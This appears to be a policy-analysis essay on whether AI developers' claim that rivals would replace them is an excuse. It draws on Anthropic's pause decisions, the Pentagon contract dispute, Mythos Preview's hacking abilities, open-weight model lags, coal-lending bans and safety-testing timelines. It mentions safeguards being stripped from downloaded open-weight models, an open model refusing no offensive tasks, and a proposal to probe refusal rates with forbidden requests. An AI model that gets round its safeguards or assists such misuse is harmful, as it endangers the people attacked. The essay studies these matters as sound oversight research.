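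OpenAI's position changed even faster. In June, Altman urged lawmakers to reject a requirement that the government approve models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September 10, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules with independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, though he added that this did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). The change may be smaller than it looks, because a law can require models to pass tests without requiring the government to approve their release. OpenAI had strong rivals in both June and September, so the presence of rivals can't explain the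 change. The July incident, or public anger about it, is a likelier cause.

Karpf notes that Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. The heads of three leading developers are on record as supporting a slowdown, so each has less excuse for saying that the others would never agree. But approval doesn't commit them to anything, and Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

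### What Anthropic did alone in November

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, went further. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as safety and security. Amodei said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

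Anthropic took these steps without waiting for rivals, which counts against the simplest cynical reading, but the steps are small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone the most dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is thus trying alone a fraction of what it would accept if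 its rivals had to do the same.

Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of investors' views, and the reaction to a six-week delay doesn't show how they would react to a delay of six months.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause is infeasible if others would carry on, which is the replacement argument. He considers it undesirable because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise doesn't mention rivals, and it is hard to reconcile with his objections to a pause. If a careful company should keep going because a careless one would otherwise take over, that reason still applies when the danger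 turns out to be greater than expected. Either Amodei thinks Anthropic should refuse to do some things even if refusing protects nobody, or he has not worked out what the company would do in that case.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's term for getting rivals to copy good practices. Mowshowitz argues that by staying ahead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best available safety measures are inadequate.

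Lifland, one of Amodei's sharper critics, wants the United States to pause AI research first and then negotiate with China. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. He therefore also accepts a form of the replacement argument, but he would use it only after testing whether China can be persuaded to stop. Amodei rules out a pause now because he thinks it is already clear enough that China can't be persuaded.

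Others think the danger is exaggerated. Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in June 2025 that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so. That October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company from competitors. Both men have interests of their own, Huang in selling chips to most of these developers and Sacks in defending the administration's policy. But people who doubt the danger don't need the replacement argument, because only someone who admits that building AI may be seriously harmful has to justify it on the grounds that others would do it.

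### Statements to investors, and the limits of words

A chief executive who makes a false statement usually suffers only some embarrassment. Anthropic's documents for its share sale carry more legal risk, because American law lets investors sue over material falsehoods and omissions in them, and the statutory protection that companies normally have for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. This risk should discourage Anthropic from telling investors one thing about safety and the public another. It does less to make Anthropic be specific, and the "wiggle room" that ABC News found in the filing would make it hard to catch the company breaking a promise. Under these rules, Anthropic would also be liable only to people who lost money on the shares, not to anyone a model might injure.

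The documents show that the replacement argument influences decisions, or at least the rules for making them. Anthropic removed a promise to pause and gave its rivals' expected behaviour as a main reason. Its 2023 policy provides part of the evidence needed to call this an excuse, because it stated that the company considered training dangerous models without adequate safeguards unacceptable. But the documents don't establish why the company changed its mind. By 2026 a pause would have cost Anthropic far more revenue than in 2023, the required safeguards had turned out to be harder to build, and the US government had lost interest in regulation. In the laboratory, Ziegler and colleagues could change what traders believed about their rivals while holding everything else constant, but at Anthropic all of these things changed together. A company could have published the same explanation whether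 it dropped its promise for money or out of concern for the world.

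## When an AI developer held back, did a rival take its place?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected its rivals to carry on. We can test such expectations against cases in which a developer held back while its rivals were free to act. In each case, it matters how soon a rival acted and whether its act was as harmful as the developer's would have been.

Suppose a company holds back a model for twelve months, and a rival releases an equally harmful one after four. Holding back delays the harm by four months. The rival has stepped in by the end of the year but not by the end of the third month, so anyone who checks only the full year may conclude that the restraint achieved nothing.

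Now suppose the company's model would have caused 10 units of harm a month, or 120 over the year. If the rival's model is equally harmful, it causes 80 units in the remaining eight months, so holding back prevents 40. If the rival's model is half as harmful, holding back prevents 80. If it is one and a half times as harmful, it causes 120 units, and holding back prevents no net harm over the year. Like the simple harm model, these calculations assume that the rival acts only because the company held back.

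### The Pentagon finds another supplier

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth met the company on February 24 and told it that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. In this case, the customer was telling the supplier that rivals could replace it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept.

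Anthropic refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei said Anthropic would help with the handover if the Pentagon wanted another provider.

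He was therefore prepared for a replacement and refused anyway, much like the honest participants in the gun experiment who turned down a job that a computer would then do. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) puts the contract at $200 million, a small loss for a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. But Hegseth had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's evidence that the label could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

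The Pentagon announced the label on February 27, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Pentagon and OpenAI had begun working on an alternative while the talks with Anthropic were failing. Replacing Anthropic's products would take longer, possibly months. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days, by early September. OpenAI declined to say whether its services would replace Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

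The table compares Anthropic's terms, as the court described them, with the extracts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, after the March 2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Many military uses, with stated exclusions | "All lawful purposes", with limits | The same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines it | No deliberate surveillance, even with personal data bought from companies; intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
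| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons by itself where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same |
| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic could not see or block misuse | OpenAI's own safeguards, cloud access only, and OpenAI staff with security clearance | The same |

OpenAI accepted a rule on weapons that is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, since it applies only where existing rules already require human control. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stand today, and that the deal doesn't allow models to run on weapons, which autonomous weapons would need.

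The February wording on surveillance covered "private information", which left out data that the government buys. Amodei had described this gap two days earlier. OpenAI and the Pentagon closed it after a public backlash, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI may also have better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has published only parts of the contract. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof.

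OpenAI clearly replaced Anthropic as the supplier. The public can't tell whether the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models for what Anthropic refused to allow, because their use on classified networks is secret. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. If that is true, Anthropic prevented little harm by refusing the terms.

Anthropic's refusal may also have made its replacement, OpenAI, less harmful. Without the refusal, fewer people would have read OpenAI's terms closely, and OpenAI might not have tightened them, though it maintains that it had the same limits in mind from the start. In the mouse experiment, by contrast, people who refused the money could not change how many mice the next person killed.

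### When the customer can punish a refusal

Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the label. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. But she found that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic just after announcing the ban, and that the government later discussed work with the company's newer Mythos model. The Pentagon apparently did not think Claude was as easy to replace as Hegseth had suggested.

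On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk label on Anthropic, issued under a different law. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November.

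Henderson's point matters for the replacement probability, r, because a government that can punish refusal raises r for every later refusal. "Someone else will do it" may then be true because the penalty for refusing is too high, rather than because the other companies lack scruples.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. That June, Google announced that it would not renew its contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. By the end of 2019, journalists were reporting that Palantir, a data analysis company, had taken over the work. That was about a year and a half after Google's announcement, but the gap in the work itself may have been much shorter, because Google kept working until its contract ended in 2019.

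In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles, and its executives cited global competition over AI. A company that holds back can therefore return to the market later and might replace the next one that refuses.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company kept the model off general sale and gave access to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It later announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations.

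A rival with similar abilities appeared almost at once. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. The two models were not necessarily equally capable, but GPT-5.5 was on sale by June, when Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) compared its running costs with those of a Chinese model.

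However, GPT-5.5 is a poor example of replacement, because OpenAI must have been building it well before April 7 and would almost certainly have released it whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic had also put Mythos Preview on general sale, attackers could have tried to get past the safeguards on either of two such models instead of only one.

Attackers who wanted a model without safeguards needed one with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and remove its restrictions. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model. Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter that such advances had made the debate about Mythos moot.

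Tests from the same summer suggest that he was too early. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July the British and American institutes together tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

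The gap had narrowed by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Finding an unknown flaw, as Mythos Preview did, is harder than working backwards from a published fix, so the study doesn't prove that an open model had caught up.

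A weaker replacement can still be more dangerous if people misuse it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible military uses, and the model refused none of them. OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and ban those who abuse it, but nobody can do that with a model people have already downloaded.

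The replacement time for Mythos Preview was a matter of weeks for a closed model with safeguards and more than three months for an open model without them.

AISI treats such a gap as time for defenders to prepare, so a delay may reduce the harm as well as postpone it. Suppose defenders with access to the withheld model fix a tenth of the remaining flaws every month. After six months, about 53% of the flaws (0.9^6) would be left for attackers to exploit, so the delay could matter even if a rival eventually caught up. The real rate is unknown, and it depends on how many defenders have the model and how quickly users install the fixes.

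### Chinese developers that held back a little

American executives often name Chinese companies as the rivals that would carry on if American companies held back. In 2026 two of those Chinese companies held back in small ways themselves. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23.

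The Next Web reported that removing some of the knowledge in Moonshot's model lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. It published the model's weights on November 4, so a skilled user can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot held back even though attackers had an alternative. A week before the release, Epoch AI had ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. A developer that found the replacement argument decisive would have left the data in. Moonshot may have worried about regulators, its reputation or the victims, and the change had little effect on ordinary use, as far as anyone has reported. The decision is weak evidence of restraint, but it counts against the claim that Chinese developers will always do whatever an American company declines to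 do.

### How long until anyone can have it?

The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a general idea of replacement time. Epoch AI's overall figures in the table are averages across many abilities. It put the gap at four months in May 2026, which was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
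| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the rows do not form a single trend. Together they suggest that a new ability becomes available to everyone, without enforceable safeguards, about three to ten months after a closed model first has it. The 2026 estimates alone suggest four to seven months. A closed rival may offer the ability sooner. AISI cautions that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026.

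These lags also come from a period when the leaders kept releasing models, and followers learn from those releases. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's evidence that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

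Suppose a follower needs four months to match a model it can query freely and ten months to match one it can't. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how much longer followers take to match a withheld model. A developer that says "they will have it in four months anyway" would be right only if it released the model. If it withheld the model, the follower would need ten months, six months longer than the published lag.

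Withholding a model does not keep all information about it from rivals. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, it showed its rivals that such a model was possible, as OpenAI had done with o1. Employees also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Leads can last much longer in other fields than in AI. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those technologies depend on factories and on skills engineers learn by doing, whereas a good idea in AI can spread through a paper or a paid account. But followers in AI still need large numbers of chips, so reading a leader's papers is not enough to take its place if it stops training.

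### What happened when banks stopped lending to coal

AI has too few developers and too short a history for good statistics on whether rivals step in when one developer holds back. Banking has enough firms and long enough records to study the same question. Over the past decade, many banks have promised to limit or end their lending to coal companies. Many economists expected this to achieve little because other lenders would replace them.

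Green and Vallee (2024) tested that expectation in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*. Coal companies tend to stay with the same banks for years, and some had long borrowed from banks that later adopted strict policies. Green and Vallee compared these companies with others of similar size in the same country and year, so national politics and coal's general decline should have affected both groups alike. If other lenders had fully replaced the departing banks, the two groups would have kept borrowing equally.

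Other banks did not appear to replace the lending lost to strict exit policies. A company one standard deviation more exposed to these policies, a typical difference between companies, borrowed about 20% less per year. Green and Vallee could not detect any move to banks without such policies, and the companies did not raise the money by selling shares instead. After 2015, a power plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in a given year. The working paper's estimate was that the policies cut emissions by about one gigaton of carbon dioxide equivalent. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowered this to 0.62 gigatons.

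The data may miss some replacement, since banks that already lent to a company could have taken larger shares of its joint loans, and those shares are poorly recorded. But replacement was clearly far from complete. The banks with exit policies had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt, and a new bank has to spend time and money learning about a borrower before it can lend with confidence.

In another case, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pushed a small number of banks to drop certain customers. But those customers fully replaced the lost loans, according to work by Sachdeva and colleagues that Green and Vallee cite. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* found that policies against mountaintop coal mining led to no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. Green and Vallee attribute this to banks not following their own policies. If they are right, rivals had no lost lending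 to replace.

An AI developer that refuses a contract alone is in much the same position as a bank in Operation Choke Point. Its customer can turn to several other suppliers, and changing AI models is usually quicker than finding a new bank. If most of the leading developers held back together, the situation would be closer to coal lending, because very few companies can train a frontier model and a newcomer would need years and billions of dollars to become one. The value of r therefore depends on how many other developers hold back, and an estimate based on a company that acted alone would be too high for a joint slowdown.

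### Why the cases do not add up to a probability

The refusals described here are too few for the share that ended in replacement to be a reliable estimate of r. If the true probability of replacement were only a half, four refusals out of four would still end in replacement once in 16 times (0.5^4).

The cases are also the ones that made the news. Suppose developers refuse 100 requests and rivals accept 50 of them. If journalists cover 30% of the requests that a rival accepts, because the rival's deal makes a better story, and 10% of the rest, readers will hear of 15 requests that a rival accepted and 5 that none did. They will conclude that r is 0.75 when it is 0.5. The bias could also run the other way, since a company has more reason to publicise a refusal that worked.

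For many refusals, there is no record of what happened next. Amodei writes that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but he doesn't say which models those companies used afterwards. OpenAI says it initially stayed out of classified military work because its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks. Outsiders can't tell whether it took a place that OpenAI had left open or would have been there anyway.

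The cases also aren't independent, because the same few companies appear in most of them and each watches how the others fare. Seeing the Pentagon punish Anthropic might make another developer more willing to accept the terms, while seeing the backlash against OpenAI might make it less willing.

Refusing to supply a model also differs from refusing to train one. The Pentagon already had other suppliers with finished models, so its search for a replacement took days at most. If a leading developer stopped training, a rival would need enough chips, staff and time to build what that developer had not built. No leading developer has yet stopped training for a year, so we have no example of the restraint that executives most often call pointless.

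## Which evidence could show whether replacement is an excuse or a reason?

The refusals and releases on record fit more than one motive. A developer that goes ahead may be making an excuse, may fear losing the race, or may sincerely believe that going ahead reduces harm. Researchers need situations in which these motives lead to different behaviour to tell them apart.

### What each motive predicts

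Suppose that a developer goes ahead if

G + L > w × (H_own − r* × H_rival).

Here G is what the developer would gain whatever its rivals did, L is what it would lose by letting them overtake it, and w is the weight it gives to harm. The term in brackets is the added harm from the simple harm model, calculated with r*, the developer's belief about the replacement probability, which may differ from the true probability r.

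If a developer sincerely wants to reduce harm, w is so large that the added harm determines its decision, and r* is an honest estimate. If it fears losing the race, L outweighs the other terms. A developer making an excuse wants G and persuades itself of an r* that makes the harm look small. In the earlier example, raising r from 0.7 to 0.9 was enough to turn a unit of added harm into a unit prevented. A bonus for the executive who decides does not make a rival more likely to act, so an r* that rises with the bonus would be a clear sign of an excuse.

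| Change | Replacement excuse | Fear of losing the race | Sincere harm reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule binds all rivals equally | Resists the rule, or finds a new justification for going ahead | Supports the rule and slows down | Supports the rule and slows down |
| The lead over rivals widens | Carries on as before | Slows down until the lead shrinks | Slows down, because quick replacement is less likely |
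| Replacement proves slow | Disputes or ignores the evidence | Slows down only if its market position is also safe | Holds back for at least as long as replacement takes |
| The private gain shrinks | Holds back more often | Carries on while falling behind would still be costly | Decides as before |

Fear of losing and sincere harm reduction predict the same thing in the first two rows. If a developer slows down once its rivals must do so too, that is evidence against the excuse, but the developer could have either of the other motives. Cases where rivals are slow to replace what a company withholds distinguish those two motives better. Suppose a company refuses to sell a hacking tool and no rival offers one for a year, but customers who wanted it move all their business to a competitor. A company that sincerely wants to reduce harm will keep refusing because the tool is still unavailable,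 while one that fears losing has a reason to start selling it.

The excuse and the fear of losing are hardest to tell apart when the private gain from a release shrinks, because the loss from coming second usually shrinks too. A fall in demand for AI would reduce both. A better test would change the reward without changing the race, for example by no longer tying executives' pay to a release date.

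The table is also based on the assumption that the excuse is meant for other people. In the vaccine markets, it may have eased people's own consciences, since fewer of them tried to trade after seeing figures from a session in which nobody else was active. A developer that used the excuse this way would hold back when its rivals did, just as a sincere one would. It would differ from a sincere developer only in its response to private gain or its reluctance to check what rivals were doing.

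### Testing time before and after a rival's release

A developer in a hurry can cut the time it spends testing a model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was giving safety evaluators days, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found in July that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks.

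Published figures show a less simple pattern. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and outside evaluators have disclosed, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it. GPT-4's system card says only that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, so the six-month figure may not measure the same thing as later figures. For each release since GPT-4 that has a clear figure, the table gives the longest stated evaluation by an independent tester.

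| Release | Date | Longest stated outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
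| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |

The evaluations lasted about 11 days on average, with no steady decline since late 2024. But none lasted 20 business days, the minimum appropriate for most systemic risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

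To find out whether rivals' releases shorten testing, a researcher could estimate

T_ij = α_i + β × R_ij + γ × X_ij + ε_ij.

T_ij is the number of days that company i tested its release j, and α_i is the company's usual testing time. R_ij is 1 if a rival released a comparable model in the previous 30 days, and 0 otherwise. X_ij stands for other influences, such as the size of the upgrade and the date, and ε_ij is the unexplained remainder. If β is −6, companies test for six fewer days after a rival's release.

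The number of releases limits what this method can detect. Suppose there are 20 releases soon after a rival's and 20 others, and testing times within each group have a standard deviation of 20 days. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be at least

(1.96 + 0.84) × 20 × √(2/20) ≈ 18 days.

The study would miss a real cut of two weeks about four times in ten. In practice it would miss such a cut more often, because a handful of companies made all the releases and releases from the same company are similar. If each group of 20 held only as much information as 10 independent releases, the smallest difference the study could detect would rise to 25 days.

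Outside evaluations vary less than that, but there are fewer of them. The ten in the table have a standard deviation of about 5.7 days. With five evaluations in each group, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.8 × 5.7 × √(2/5), or about 10 days, so the comparison would detect a difference only if a company had almost eliminated outside testing.

Many factors could confound this comparison. Minor upgrades need less testing and may be what companies rush out in reply to a rival. Automated tests have become faster. Two companies may release models in the same month because both received new chips the previous year. A company that expects a rival's launch may cut its testing beforehand, so the cut would be wrongly counted among releases that didn't follow a rival's launch. Companies also choose whether to disclose testing times.

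Even a convincing negative β would fit all three motives. A sincere developer might test less once an equally dangerous model is on sale, because its own release would then add less harm. To tell the motives apart, the researcher would have to separate rivals' releases that threaten sales from those that make a dangerous ability available. A rival's cheaper and more popular coding assistant gives a company reason to fear losing customers, but no reason to think that the harm from its own biology model will happen anyway. If companies shorten biological testing after such a launch, sincere harm reduction can't explain it.

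Outside researchers could get more data from safeguards than from release dates. Each week they could send the same 1,000 forbidden requests to every major model and record how many each one refused. With that many requests, they could detect a fall in refusals from 95% to about 92% and see whether it followed a rival's launch. They would need the companies' permission, or at least a promise not to ban them for sending the requests.

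A researcher could compare testing times in a few weeks using public documents. The weekly requests would take more resources, but a small institute could still manage them. If testing and safeguards held steady after commercially threatening launches, or if testing became longer when a rival ran into technical trouble and the pressure eased, that would count against the view that replacement is an excuse. Neither method covers what happens before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

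### Support for rules that bind everyone

Companies' positions on laws that would bind all of them are partly public, and they differ. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI wants the government's existing testing centre to play a larger part, but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Google proposes an industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own models. Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

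Statements of principle cost little, so positions on particular bills are better evidence:

| Bill | Positions on record |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic first asked for amendments and was neutral on the final version |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI took no public position; several trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments |
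| Massachusetts Senate provision (2026) | Anthropic supports it; OpenAI objects |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI supports parts of it, including independent audits |

The SB 1047 entries come from *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025). The SB 53 entries come from a California State Assembly committee analysis and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

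The Massachusetts provision is a useful test because it would apply equally to the leading developers. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that independent reviewers would assess each developer's models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The state would publish the results but could not use them to stop development. OpenAI argues that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people, and that differing state rules cause confusion. It prefers the Illinois law, under which auditors check once a year whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Google sides with OpenAI in the dispute.

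Neither of OpenAI's objections is about rivals continuing their work. That suggests competition is not its only reason to resist delay, but it is far from proof that OpenAI is making an excuse. In September the company also backed a measure in Congress to require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as its first support for a federal audit requirement. The Massachusetts provision may not become law. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the state's House passed a version of the bill without it, and that the two chambers have until January 5, 2027 to agree.

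Researchers should also check that a rule binds the rivals a company names. Zuckerberg's argument is about America's lead, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers, so he can oppose the law without contradicting himself. OpenAI could not use the same defence if it had blamed its haste on Google, because the law would bind Google too.

Companies' positions on bills that limit the pace of development would be better evidence than their positions on audit bills, since a company can pass an audit without slowing down. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a government centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This is close to the joint slowdown several chief executives have called for. If those executives oppose the bill, they should be able to name a defect in it and propose a version that fixes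 the defect.

Lobbying records are limited evidence because spending totals don't show whether the money went towards passing a bill or killing it. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The filings also list topics. In early 2026, Anthropic named military procurement and supply chain risk, while OpenAI named copyright and cybersecurity (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). Hillier warns in *Feeling the Elephant* that "disclosure does not equal honesty". A company can also stay silent while a trade group opposes a bill for it. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025*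 gives its writer's impression that the companies are more hostile to regulation in private than in public.

A simple calculation shows how much an observer can learn from one public position. Suppose a sincere company would support a given bill with probability 0.8, and so would one that fears losing the race. A company making an excuse might still support it with probability 0.4, to look responsible or to burden smaller competitors. If the observer initially puts the probability of an excuse at 50%, the company's support lowers it to 33% and its opposition raises it to 75%. Neither result helps distinguish a sincere company from one that fears losing, because both would support the bill equally often.

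### A vote in which replaceability reduced support

The assumption that replaceable people want rules for everyone may be wrong. Holzmann tested it with 1,863 people, broadly representative of German adults. Each could buy up to two products that existed only in the experiment. Every purchase earned the buyer €2 and cancelled part of a donation that would have offset 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Some participants had a market to themselves, while others shared the two available products with a second buyer, who could take whatever the first had left. Participants then voted in groups of 25 on a carbon price that would take €1 of the €2 from each purchase.

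Holzmann expected people in shared markets to vote for the price more often, because it would also restrain the other buyer. Instead, their support was about five percentage points lower than the 40.1% among people with their own market. This gap appeared only when the revenue went to the state budget, not when it went to participants or environmental projects.

This result is uncertain because the unadjusted difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. It became significant once Holzmann adjusted for mistakes on questions testing whether participants understood the rules. Among people who made no mistakes, the drop was as large as 6.8 points. But the shared market had more complicated rules, so the people who made no mistakes there may not be comparable with those who made none in the simpler market.

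Holzmann suggests that participants disliked pricing other people out of the market. Those who expected the price to reduce purchases the most were less likely to vote for it when the state kept the money. An AI company might likewise accept a limit on everyone but object to the agency enforcing it or to where the fines would go. To find out whether a company opposes restraint itself, researchers should therefore compare its responses to several versions of the same rule.

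Another of Holzmann's results is a bigger problem for this method. The number of products people bought did not predict how they voted. If the same is true of companies, their position on a law may reveal little about why they build risky models without one.

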